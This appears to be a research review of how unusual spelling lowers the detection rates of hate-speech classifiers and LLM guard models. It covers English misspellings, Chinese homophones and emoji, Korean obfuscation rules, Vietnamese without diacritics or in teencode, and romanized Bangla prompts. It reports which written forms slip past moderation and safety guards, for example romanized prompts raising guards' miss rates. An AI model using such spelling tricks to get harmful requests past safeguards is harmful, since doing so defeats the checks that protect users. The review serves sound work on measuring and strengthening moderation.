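| Missing letters | 74.3 | 59.3 | 47.9 |
| Missing spaces | 80.1 | 68.1 | 51.1 |
| Extra spaces inside words | 74.0 | 43.9 | 37.6 |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 68.2 | 48.0 | 43.9 |
| Standard spelling (calculated from the totals) | 95 | 83 | 73 |

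Unusual spelling reduced the share of hateful sentences that each of the three systems caught by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points on average. The last row covers different sentences, including slurs and veiled insults, so the comparison is less precise than a paired one. A fourth system, SiftNinja, caught only 9% of all the hateful sentences, too few to judge the effect of spelling.

NoisyHate pairs toxic sentences in standard spelling with versions that each contain one real misspelling. Perspective caught 81.4% of the standard versions and 67.2% of the misspelled ones. The next best system on the misspelled versions, a BERT classifier, caught 55.7%. Every sentence in the set is toxic, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%, and the test doesn't measure how often misspellings in harmless sentences cause false alarms. It may also exaggerate the drop, because Ye and colleagues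 used another BERT classifier to find the word that mattered most to the verdict and misspelled that one, which isn't how people who misspell out of habit choose words.

Misspellings chosen to evade a classifier can reduce detection far more than habitual ones. Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. When they replaced words at random with real people's misspellings, its score fell from 0.95 to 0.90 with a quarter of each comment altered and to 0.82 with half altered. When a program chose the most effective alterations from both real and machine-made misspellings, the score fell to 0.12. They call the score precision, but since all the comments were toxic, it is presumably the share that Perspective caught. A BERT classifier trained on misspellings from a separate collection of news comments held fairly steady under the random changes.

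Nobody will be able to repeat these tests after December 31, 2026, when Perspective will stop working, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective and describes how Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When another team rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The tests from 2017, 2020 and 2022 therefore probably measured three different models with the same name. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but these can't show how it would have scored a new respelling.

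Large language models can now do the same job, and most can read common English respellings. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked several models for the standard form of each informal spelling in its test. Most got all of them right, and only the very small Gemma 2-2b scored below 90%.

A model may recognize an altered word and still misclassify the sentence. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three language models that weren't trained to detect hate speech. Mistral missed 33% of hateful sentences with extra spaces and 27% of those with digits or symbols in place of letters. Flan-T5 missed 25% and 22%, and Llama-3 missed 8% and 6%. But Llama-3 also wrongly flagged 94% of the sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, so it may do well on misspelled hate speech mainly because it flags so much.

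In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries and found that they often rely on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. Such systems should be sensitive to how people spell those names. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested specially trained classifiers, Perspective and the language model GPT-5.1 on tweets in several languages. It concludes that fully automatic moderation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate. Spelling, context and quotation were among the sources of error for the trained classifiers.

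### Chinese: homophones and emoji

Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can replace one with another that sounds the same. The sentence then looks wrong but still sounds right when read aloud. An English misspelling usually breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces, whereas the substituted Chinese character is an ordinary one with a different meaning. Similarly, a Vietnamese word can turn into another word when it loses its diacritics.

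For *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) started with 4,582 labelled sentences from Chinese social media, half of them offensive. They made one version with homophones and another with emoji, altering about 30% of each sentence. Where no emoji matched a word's meaning, they used one for a similar-sounding word, so readers sometimes have to work out the word from the sound of the emoji's name. They altered the harmless sentences too, so the experiment, unlike NoisyHate, counts false alarms as well as misses.

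The table gives macro-F1 scores with instructions in Chinese. COLDetector is a Chinese classifier based on BERT. The team trained the three open language models on a separate set of ordinary Chinese comments but used GPT-4o without further training.

| Model | Original | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COLDetector | 62.5 | 58.2 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68.9 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.1 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
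| Qwen1.5-MoE | 70.0 | 66.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.4 |

All the models' scores fell, but by only 1 to 7 points, partly because most of the models weren't good at the task to begin with. Random guessing would score about 50 on this balanced set, so Qwen's drop from 70 to 64 removes almost a third of its advantage over chance. A simple list of offensive words did far worse, although its reported fall from 30.0 to 0.3 can't be in macro-F1, because a list that matched nothing would still score about 33.

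The language of the instruction sometimes affected scores more than the emoji did. GPT-4o scored 62.1 on the emoji version when the instruction was in English, 13 points lower than when it was in Chinese. Its results on altered Chinese therefore depend partly on the language of the instruction.

Xiao and colleagues added pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, which could help models recognize homophones by showing their shared pronunciation. They report that it made every model worse, but their figures show a small gain on homophones for GPT-4o, which rose from 72.7 to 74.1 when it received pinyin along with the text. On the original sentences, its score fell from 79.6 to 76.3.

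The small gain is probably noise. In another test, the models received only pinyin, which should be identical for the original and homophone versions. The three open models scored exactly the same on both, but GPT-4o's scores differed by 2 to 3 points, which suggests how much its results vary by chance. The 7-point drop on homophones is well outside that range.

A model can also label a sentence correctly while misunderstanding it. The team asked GPT-4o and two Chinese annotators to explain a few of the altered sentences. In one case, GPT-4o correctly called a sentence offensive but misunderstood what the writer was saying, while an annotator worked out the meaning. That label would still count as a success in the table. These are only a few examples, and the study didn't measure how many of the altered sentences people could read. The team chose the 30% rate because heavier alteration made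 sentences hard to understand. A later dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, uses naturally occurring posts, so the question of whether researchers' alterations made the text unreadable doesn't arise.

No model in the experiment learned from altered text, so it can't show whether such training would help.

### Korean: five classes of change

Korean script, Hangeul, combines letters into square blocks, one for each syllable. A writer can change one letter in a block, replace it with a similar-looking shape, or rearrange whole blocks, and Korean readers can usually still understand the text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, had Korean language experts study disguised reviews on travel and map sites such as Agoda and Google Maps. From these reviews, they derived 17 obfuscation rules in five classes.

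They then applied the rules to 2,294 pairs of sentences, each made up of a toxic sentence and its neutral version. They altered every pair three times, using two, three and then four rules at once, which produced the 6,882 altered pairs of the KOTOX dataset. The last column shows how often HateBERT, an English BERT model for abusive language, misclassified sentences with each class of change after training on KOTOX.

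| Class | What changes | What a reader relies on | Errors |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Phonological | Letters, while the sound stays similar | Sound | 27% |
| Iconological | Characters, replaced by look-alikes or rotated | Shape | 29% |
| Transliteration | Script, or a word replaced by a foreign one | Sound and some knowledge of the other language | 29% |
| Syntactic | Spaces or the order of syllables | Context | 35% |
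| Pragmatic | Nothing in the words, but symbols and emoji appear among them | Ignoring the additions | 36% |

Each sentence contains at least two changes, so an error counted against one class may belong to another. Small differences in the last column mean little.

The KOTOX team measured the effect of training data by training classifiers on standard sentences, altered sentences or both. The F1 scores are below.

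| Classifier | Training text | Standard test | Altered test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HateBERT | Standard | 76.7 | 65.9 |
| | Altered | 77.2 | 71.7 |
| | Both | 78.4 | 71.3 |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 91.9 | 70.0 |
| | Altered | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| | Both | 92.7 | 86.9 |
| XLM-R | Standard | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| | Altered | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| | Both | 96.2 | 88.1 |

Training on altered text raised every score on the altered test without lowering any score on the standard one. XLM-R's apparent gain of 36 points is a less reliable guide than RoBERTa's gain of 15, because XLM-R's score on altered text after standard training had a reported spread of 27 points across three training runs. The reported spread of 48 points for XLM-R's score on standard text is impossible with an average of 95, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

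The same 17 rules produced both the training and the test sentences. The classifiers may have learned to undo these particular rules, and a writer who uses a different one might still get past them. Lee and colleagues tested whether training helped language models restore real disguised text, but they didn't test the classifiers on it.

In that task, called deobfuscation, a model receives an altered neutral sentence and has to write the standard version. The chrF metric scores the answer from 0 to 100, based on how many short character sequences it shares with the original sentence.

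| Who restored the text | No examples | Five examples | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 19.4 | 36.3 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 34.4 |
| Bllossom | 14.1 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8 | 52.6 | not trained |

Three native Korean speakers averaged 82.1 on 500 of the test sentences. This is better evidence than anything in the Chinese study that the disguised text kept most of its meaning, because people who saw only that text could reconstruct most of the original. The models did far worse, including two built specifically for Korean. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap.

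On 144 real disguised reviews, the trained models scored 22 to 31. These scores were lower than on KOTOX but well above the 6 to 16 that the same models scored on these reviews without training or examples. Training on artificial changes therefore helped with real ones, at least on reviews from the kinds of site the rules came from.

### What models recover by sound, shape and context

Lee and colleagues broke down the trained Qwen model's restoration scores on Korean text by rule, and the scores differed widely within the same class of rules. The results therefore don't support a simple ranking in which sound is easy and context is hard. Qwen scored 53 when the rule added an initial consonant and only 35 when it added a vowel sound, although both changes roughly preserve the pronunciation. An added consonant is easy to remove, but the altered vowel could have come from several different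 syllables. Among the syntactic rules, Qwen scored 49 on sentences with shifted spaces and 37 on those with reordered syllables.

What seems to matter more is how many originals could have produced the altered form. That fits the information-loss explanation for missing Vietnamese diacritics.

Changing the script causes problems in other languages too. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the English tests to ten languages and ran them on XLM-T, a multilingual classifier. It caught 89% of hateful Mandarin sentences with homophones and 88% of those with characters split into their visual parts, but only 77% of those in pinyin. In Arabic, it caught 61% of hateful sentences in Arabizi and 83–86% of those with repeated letters, some Latin characters or accepted alternative spellings. Readers who know pinyin or Arabizi can sound out the words, but a classifier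 can recognize them only if it was trained on enough text in that form.

These figures make the classifier look better than it is, because the spelling tests contain only hateful sentences and XLM-T also flagged harmless Arabic sentences very often. Its hate speech training used labelled data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, with none in Mandarin or Arabic. The gap between Arabizi and the other Arabic spellings is more informative than any single percentage.

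Errors in restoring a text and errors in judging it can also occur separately. HateBERT performed worst on text with inserted symbols and emoji, yet Qwen removed them almost perfectly. When the team asked Qwen to restore toxic sentences and make them polite at the same time, it often only restored them. About 80% of its outputs stayed closer to the toxic original than to the polite version.

When Qwen couldn't work out an altered word, it usually wrote a plausible one instead, so altered characters survived in only about 1% of its outputs. A moderator who saw only the restored sentence would read fluent, standard Korean and couldn't tell that the writer had said something else.

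## Experiments with Vietnamese without diacritics and in teencode

Two studies have removed the diacritics from Vietnamese test data and measured how much worse classifiers did. They are the 2023 paper that introduced ViSoBERT and an October 2026 study of four newer models. Both used the 6,680 test comments in ViHSD, which are labeled hate, offensive or clean. The 2023 paper also rewrote existing teencode in standard spelling, while the 2026 study added teencode to comments.

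### ViSoBERT and its rivals in 2023

Nguyen and colleagues compared three models. PhoBERT had learned from Vietnamese Wikipedia and news, TwHIN-BERT from seven billion tweets in more than 100 languages, and ViSoBERT from one gigabyte of Vietnamese comments on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. The team trained each model on five tasks: recognising emotions, detecting hate speech, judging sentiment, detecting spam reviews, and marking the hateful words inside a comment. They then stripped the diacritics from 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the marked words in each comment. These are the macro-F1 scores for hate speech detection on ViHSD:

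| Marked words stripped | PhoBERT | TwHIN-BERT | ViSoBERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 65.1 | 65.2 | 68.8 |
| 25% | 62.0 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| 50% | 59.4 | 55.2 | 65.3 |
| 75% | 58.4 | 52.2 | 65.1 |
| All | 55.4 | 51.3 | 64.9 |

With every mark gone, ViSoBERT lost 3.9 points, PhoBERT 9.7 and TwHIN-BERT 13.9. (The paper prints TwHIN-BERT's loss as 12.99, which is the figure for 75% removal.)

PhoBERT lost almost six points more than ViSoBERT. Lost information can't explain the gap, because all three models received the same comments without diacritics. Nor can size, because the version of PhoBERT in this test has 370 million parameters and ViSoBERT has 97 million. Nguyen and colleagues credit ViSoBERT's training on social media comments, many of which presumably lacked diacritics. ViSoBERT also has its own tokenizer, and the experiment doesn't separate the tokenizer's effect from that of the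 training data. TwHIN-BERT was also trained on social media, but on posts from Twitter, which few people in Vietnam use.

Scores fell unevenly as more words lost their diacritics. Removing the diacritics from a quarter of the words that had them caused more than half of ViSoBERT's total drop. TwHIN-BERT lost only 2 points at that stage and another 8 when the share rose to half.

The effect also depended heavily on the task. This table gives the macro-F1 points that each model lost when all diacritics were missing:

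| Task | PhoBERT | TwHIN-BERT | ViSoBERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotion | 18.6 | 17.6 | 7.4 |
| Sentiment | 13.9 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| Hate speech | 9.7 | 13.9 | 3.9 |
| Spam reviews | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Marking hateful words | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last row is surprising, because a model that has to locate the hateful words would seem to need correct spelling most. The models may have been trained on text without diacritics. The paper describes removing diacritics "from the datasets of five downstream tasks", which may include the training comments as well as the test comments. Removing diacritics from 75% of the marked words also hurt this task more than removing them from all of them (by 0.5 to 1.0 points). That would make sense if the training data were treated the same way, since partial removal leaves each word with two spellings and complete removal leaves it with one.

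If so, these figures come from classifiers that had already adapted to text without diacritics. A platform that trained its classifier on standard spelling could see a larger drop in performance on comments without diacritics.

### Rewriting teencode in standard spelling

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the comments through rules that replace teencode and other informal spellings with standard ones. This raised macro-F1 for hate speech by 0.27 points for PhoBERT, 0.45 for TwHIN-BERT and 0.08 for ViSoBERT. All three models got worse at detecting spam reviews, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. According to the paper, this is probably because some reviewers repeat letters to make a review longer, and the rules erase this sign of spam.

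The paper concludes that the gains are small and unstable and hardly justify the effort of writing the rules. For comparison, deleting the emojis from the hate speech comments lowered ViSoBERT's score by 1.8 points.

This result does not show that teencode is harmless. The models had trained on comments that contained teencode, so they could have learned the common forms. The rules may also have missed many spellings or corrected some wrongly. The experiment measured what one set of rules could add to a trained classifier, and it provides little evidence about classifiers trained on little teencode.

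### Four decision models in 2026

Ha and colleagues avoided the doubt about training data by giving the models no examples of the tasks. They tested four "decision models", which pick one option from a list instead of writing text. Each model received an instruction, the text, and the possible labels with a short description of each. JEV runs on its developer's servers. The other three, LAYA, GLiNER and Quyet, are small open models with around 300 million parameters each.

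The tests covered 13 settings from 12 Vietnamese datasets. Tasks included identifying a text's topic, emotion or sentiment, detecting hate speech, recognizing the intent behind a request, and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Quyet can't handle more than ten labels, so it wasn't tested on the setting with 28. All four models were tested on the other 12.

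Ha and colleagues changed the test texts in three ways:

- Diacritic removal deleted every tone and vowel mark and changed đ to d.
- The teencode program looked words up in a slang dictionary and replaced most of those it found, as in *không* to *ko*.
- The typo program imitated slips on a Vietnamese keyboard and swapped, deleted or doubled letters. It also stripped the marks from some words.

The average losses in macro-F1 across the 12 shared settings were:

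| Model | Score on original text | No diacritics | Typos | Teencode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JEV | 69.4 | −9.5 | −3.1 | −1.1 |
| LAYA | 44.6 | −13.8 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| GLiNER | 31.3 | −14.8 | −3.9 | −1.0 |
| Quyet | 54.1 | −15.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 |

Removing diacritics lowered the score in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and setting. The exception was LAYA on customer complaints, where it gained 1.9 points without diacritics and 9.6 with typos. LAYA labelled 480 of the 549 original texts as "not a complaint", when only 270 were. Typos reduced the number it labelled this way to 291.

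Without diacritics, JEV lost between 2.5 points, on one topic test, and 18.6 points, on emotions. Its second-largest loss was 16.1 points, on hate speech in ViHSD. It lost 8.2 points on a separate dataset of toxic comments, so the ViHSD figure shouldn't be generalized to all Vietnamese moderation.

Again, lost information can't fully explain the drop in scores. On one inference dataset, JEV lost 3.5 points without diacritics, while LAYA lost 31.6 and Quyet 24.5 on the same sentences. Some of the loss may still be unavoidable, because Ha and colleagues kept the original labels. A model that guesses wrong is marked wrong even when the stripped comment no longer shows which word the writer meant.

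Average scores also understate how many individual verdicts change. Without diacritics, JEV's accuracy fell by only 7.5 points, but it gave a different answer for 19.6% of the texts. It went from right to wrong on 11.7%, from wrong to right on 4.2%, and from one wrong answer to another on 3.6%. LAYA changed its answer for more than half of the texts.

The low figures for teencode apply to a mild form of it. The program used a dictionary to replace whole words and left the diacritics on all the others. It altered about half of the ViHSD comments and 3.3% of their characters. Neither study tested text that combines abbreviations, substituted letters and missing diacritics, such as *Hn 2 vc mun dj choj oh cv hem?*

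The ViHSD comments were already informal, so they give a hint about how people really type. Removing diacritics changed 91.5% of them, compared with 99.9% of the student feedback in another dataset. The other 8.5% of the ViHSD comments had no diacritics to remove. At most, that is the share whose writers had left out every diacritic, because some of these comments may be in English or contain only words that never carry one.

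### Is removing diacritics really the worst change?

Ha and colleagues conclude that diacritic removal does the most damage, and per message it clearly does. But it also changes far more of each message than the other two edits. Dividing JEV's loss on ViHSD by the share of characters edited gives a different picture:

| Change | Characters edited | JEV's loss in macro-F1 | Loss per 1% edited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
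| No diacritics | 18.99% | 16.07 | 0.85 |
| Typos | 7.23% | 4.97 | 0.69 |
| Teencode | 3.30% | 2.39 | 0.72 |

Removing diacritics reduced JEV's performance 6.7 times as much as teencode did overall, but only 1.2 times as much for the same amount of editing. Most of the difference arises because removing diacritics changes more text.

In the same calculation over the 12 shared settings, diacritic removal doesn't consistently cause the largest loss. For each 1% of characters edited, JEV lost 0.48 points from missing diacritics and 0.52 from typos, while Quyet lost 0.78 and 0.77. LAYA lost clearly more from missing diacritics (0.69) than from typos (0.49). Teencode caused the smallest loss by this measure for all four models, between 0.17 and 0.40 points.

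These rates are rough, partly because the loss isn't proportional to the share of characters edited, even for the same kind of edit. Removing the diacritics from a quarter of the words that have them in ViHSD should edit a little under 5% of the characters. At that level, the 2023 results give a loss of about 0.47 points per 1% of characters edited for ViSoBERT, which falls to 0.21 when all diacritics are removed. For TwHIN-BERT, the rate rises from about 0.44 to 0.73.

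Counting changes by character also affects the comparison. Turning *không* into *ko* takes four edits and turning *ngủ* into *ngu* takes one, but each changes only one word. Counting altered words instead would make teencode look worse relative to diacritic removal. Because the typo program also strips some diacritics, part of the damage attributed to typos comes from missing diacritics.

Typing without diacritics is the most damaging of the three habits because people who do it usually leave out all the marks, so a platform would face something like JEV's full 16-point loss. But there is little evidence that a missing mark does more harm than another edit of the same size, as we would expect if the main problem were different words ending up with the same spelling. Testing this still requires an experiment that strips diacritics from only as much text as teencode changes.

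### When a stable score means nothing

The four models had the following macro-F1 scores on ViHSD. The original scores combine the study's main results with its separate figures for the language of the label descriptions.

| Model | Original | No diacritics | Typos | Teencode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JEV | 59.7 | 43.6 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| LAYA | 39.0 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 38.6 |
| Quyet | 16.4 | 10.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
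| GLiNER | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

Changes in spelling barely affected GLiNER's results because it labelled almost every comment as hate, including 6,678 of the 6,680 original comments. Only about 10% of those are hate, so its accuracy was 10.3%. A platform that used GLiNER would catch practically all hate speech in any spelling, but it would also flag practically every other comment.

Quyet's small loss is also misleading, because its ViHSD score was already low before anyone altered the spelling. Ha and colleagues used the label descriptions that gave each model its best average across all the tasks. For Quyet these were in Vietnamese, which cut its ViHSD score from 30.6 to 16.4. Without diacritics, Quyet lost 36% of that lower score, while JEV lost 27% of its own.

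JEV is therefore the only one of the four whose ViHSD results are very informative about a usable classifier. Even so, ViSoBERT scored higher on comments with all diacritics removed (64.9) than JEV did on the originals (59.7). ViSoBERT had the advantage of training on labelled ViHSD comments, and the comparison suggests that such training can help a lot.

Macro-F1 also hides the direction of the errors. Suppose that a classifier screens 100 hateful and 900 clean comments, and that its macro-F1 is 88.9 in standard spelling. Removing the diacritics could lower the score to 77.5 in two very different ways (the counts are invented):

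| | Hateful comments missed | Clean comments flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard spelling | 20 | 20 | 88.9 |
| Unmarked, more misses | 50 | 20 | 77.5 |
| Unmarked, more false alarms | 20 | 83 | 77.5 |

In the second row, hateful comments go undetected when people type them without diacritics. In the third, four times as many harmless comments are flagged when people type them that way. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more of the hateful comments but also flag more of the harmless ones, so the two problems need different remedies.

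For JEV on ViHSD, the study gives only the change in the score, so the 16-point loss could come from either kind of error or both. In the 2023 paper, PhoBERT's accuracy without diacritics was 81.3%. Labelling every comment clean would give about 83%, assuming that the test set has the same mix of labels as the training set. PhoBERT could only score lower than that by wrongly flagging more clean comments than it correctly identified as hate or offensive, so false alarms were evidently a large part of its problem.

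### One small word

Teencode barely changed the average scores, but in many of the texts the altered word made no difference to the answer. Ha and colleagues therefore looked separately at *không* ("not"), which reverses the meaning of a sentence. They picked 194 sentence pairs from the inference datasets, each with *không* in the second sentence but not in the first. They replaced it with a short form such as *ko* or *k* and changed nothing else. They left out fixed expressions such as *không khí* ("air"), where *không* doesn't mean "not".

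| Model | "Contradiction" answers, *không* | "Contradiction" answers, short form | Accuracy, *không* | Accuracy, short form |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JEV | 50.0% | 46.9% | 83.0% | 78.4% |
| Quyet | 58.8% | 56.7% | 74.2% | 70.1% |
| LAYA | 52.1% | 31.4% | 67.0% | 44.9% |
| GLiNER | 23.7% | 9.3% | 35.1% | 24.2% |

Changing a single word lowered LAYA's accuracy by 22 points, although teencode lowered it by an average of only 0.5 points across all tasks. LAYA stopped detecting many of the contradictions, as if the "not" had disappeared. GLiNER's results are less informative because its accuracy was close to chance for three possible answers even before the change. JEV and Quyet were affected much less, but they still got eight or nine more of the 194 pairs wrong.

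Since *ko* is so easy to recognise as *không*, LAYA's failure looks like unfamiliarity with the spelling, which more informal training text could fix. The failure would matter in moderation, where removing *ko* from *nó ko ngu* ("he isn't stupid") turns a defence of somebody into the insult *nó ngu*. However, the test used formal inference sentences, and nobody has repeated it with toxic comments.

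### Why French loses less

People often leave out French diacritics too, but this seems to do much less harm. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on seven kinds of French multiple-choice question. In separate versions of the questions, they removed diacritics (*ecole* for *école*, "school"), dropped apostrophes, or replaced letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard.

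Removing diacritics from about 10% of the words lowered the models' accuracy by an average of only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Typos in about 10% of the words lowered it by 0.9 to 4.0 points and were the most harmful of the three changes for every model. This comes closer to comparing changes of equal size, which the Vietnamese study did not do.

The French result can't be assumed to hold for Vietnamese. Yu and colleagues left out words that become a different common word without their marks, such as *où* ("where"), which becomes *ou* ("or"), and *sûr* ("sure"), which becomes *sur* ("on"). This left enough text to test in French, but most Vietnamese words become ambiguous without their marks, so the same rule would exclude most of the text. The French test also altered a tenth of the words, whereas a Vietnamese writer who skips diacritics alters nearly all of them.

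The French study also used much larger models than LAYA, GLiNER and Quyet, and it reported accuracy instead of macro-F1. Its small losses could therefore reflect the language, the light editing, the stronger models or all of these. Running the same six models on Vietnamese with all diacritics removed would help show which.

In the French tests, when an altered spelling turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model's first and second choices had usually been close before the change. Across the three kinds of change, 63–94% of these reversals at the heavier level of editing came from the quarter of correct answers where the two choices had been closest. Toxicity classifiers may behave the same way, in which case missing diacritics would mostly affect borderline comments, which human moderators also find hardest.

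### No refusal test on unmarked Vietnamese

These experiments all measure classification, and none tested whether a chatbot would refuse a harmful request. Their results can't replace such a test. A chatbot may still refuse a harmful request it has misread, and it may refuse less often when diacritics are missing even if it understands the text.

No published study seems to have compared how often a language model refuses the same harmful requests written with and without Vietnamese diacritics. Large multilingual tests don't make this comparison either. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) covers four altered forms of 18 languages, including Korean, Indonesian and Yorùbá, but not Vietnamese. Work on Vietnamese with larger models has looked at other kinds of variation. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) compares ten models, including GPT-4o, on standard Vietnamese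 and six dialect versions of each question, which change the wording as well as the spelling.

The missing experiment would require fairly few resources. It needs a few hundred harmful requests and as many harmless ones, each written in standard Vietnamese, in Vietnamese without diacritics, and in teencode. Vietnamese readers would need to confirm that the three versions have the same meaning.

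## Guard models tested on one prompt in several written forms

A guard model that misses a harmful prompt in romanized Bangla may handle Latin letters poorly, or it may handle Bangla poorly in any script. To tell which, a study has to keep the language fixed and change only the written form. BanglaShield (Kabir et al., October 2026) does this. Other studies compare English with Vietnamese and neighbouring languages in standard spelling, which gives an idea of how much difficulty the language alone causes.

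### The language gap in standard spelling

*SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) used Google Translate to translate unsafe English prompts into nine languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Burmese. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, caught 59% of the English prompts and 50% of the translated ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 60% of the English prompts and 29% of the translated ones. No native speakers checked the translations, so translation errors may account for some of the drop.

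Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, removed most of this doubt by having bilingual annotators correct machine translations of 600 English prompts, 349 of them harmful, into seven languages. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, later ran the same prompts through newer guards, including one of their own. The rates below at which guards labelled unsafe prompts as safe are calculated from the published F1 scores and false alarm rates.

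| Guard | English prompts missed | Vietnamese missed | Burmese missed | Safe Vietnamese prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SEA-Guard (12B) | 4% | 8% | 15% | 25.5% |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 7% | 9% | 23% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 11% | 11% | 24% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 21% | 26% | 43% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 46% | 59% | 100% | 3.2% |

The four open guards missed at most 5 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in Vietnamese than in English. In Burmese they missed two to four times as many as in English, and OpenAI's service flagged nothing. None of these studies tested Vietnamese without diacritics or in teencode. If one of the open guards did much worse on Vietnamese without diacritics, the language itself would be unlikely to explain it.

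The guards that miss few harmful prompts also flag many harmless ones, so the miss rates depend partly on how readily each guard flags prompts. Operators can adjust this by changing the threshold for flagging. In the 2025 paper, Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 had its best F1 score when it flagged prompts with an estimated chance of being harmful of about 10% or more, instead of the usual 50%.

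Subject matter seems to affect guards even more than language does. Tasawong and colleagues tested guards on clearly harmful or harmless prompts about local places and people, and on requests for content that might break local taboos. They scored the guards by the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds. The average score was about 43 points lower on the taboo prompts in English and about 42 points lower in the regional languages. Part of that drop arises because harmful prompts made up half of the first set but only 22% of the second. A guard that guessed at random would score about 50 on the first set and about 22 on the second.

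SEA-Guard tried to fix the problem by training on 870,000 examples per language that language models wrote about local topics, instead of on translated English examples. Small surface changes to a harmful prompt still lowered the guards' harm scores, though SEA-Guard's fell least.

### How BanglaShield pairs its prompts

Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six public datasets and sorted them into four grades. Safe prompts ask for nothing harmful. Offensive prompts insult or discriminate without asking for harmful help. Harmful prompts ask for help that carries a low or medium risk, and severe prompts ask for high-risk help. They set aside 2,049 for testing: 698 safe, 314 offensive, 538 harmful and 499 severe.

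Every prompt exists in three written forms with the same label. The original is in Bangla script. A translation model made the romanized version, with instructions to change only the script. For the code-switched version, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu translations and kept the Bangla word order. Here is part of a safe prompt from a dissatisfied customer:

| Written form | Text |
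|---|---|
| Bangla script | কীভাবে সহায়তা চাইব? |
| Romanized | kibhabe sohayota chaibo? |
| Code-switched | কীভাবে for চাইব? |
| Meaning | How should I ask for help? |

In the code-switched version, the program replaced *sohayota* ("help") with "for", so a reader can't tell what the customer wants to ask for. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the grammar of real code-switching, and nobody checked the results by hand. The romanized prompts are the better test because they at least keep the original words in order.

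Using the same prompts throughout is the study's great strength. *BanglaVeilGuard*, for example, doesn't repeat each prompt in all six of its written forms.

### Romanized prompts get past most systems

The team asked six language models to grade each prompt. They also ran three guard models, which only answer "safe" or "unsafe". PolyGuard's training data covers 17 languages, but not Bangla. IndicGuard does cover Bangla. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (*IndicGuard*, 2026) trained it on safety data they had translated into ten South Asian languages with Google Translate.

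The first three columns give the unsafe-as-safe rate, and the last two give the share of safe prompts that each system flagged.

| System | Bangla script | Code-switched | Romanized | Safe flagged, Bangla script | Safe flagged, romanized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
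| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| TigerLLM (built for Bangla) | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| **Average of the six** | **47.0%** | **49.1%** | **63.4%** | | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

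On average, the six language models labeled almost half of the unsafe prompts safe in Bangla script and nearly two thirds when the prompts were romanized. Much of the increase comes from Command A+, which labeled almost every romanized prompt safe. Without it, the average still rises from 46.6% to 58.6%, a large change given that the words and their order are the same. None of the six was among the strongest models available in October 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how those models would do.

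PolyGuard's results are easier to picture as counts:

| Grade | Test prompts | Missed in Bangla script | Missed when romanized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offensive | 314 | 119 | 224 |
| Harmful | 538 | 242 | 370 |
| Severe | 499 | 81 | 222 |
| All unsafe | 1,351 | 442 | 816 |

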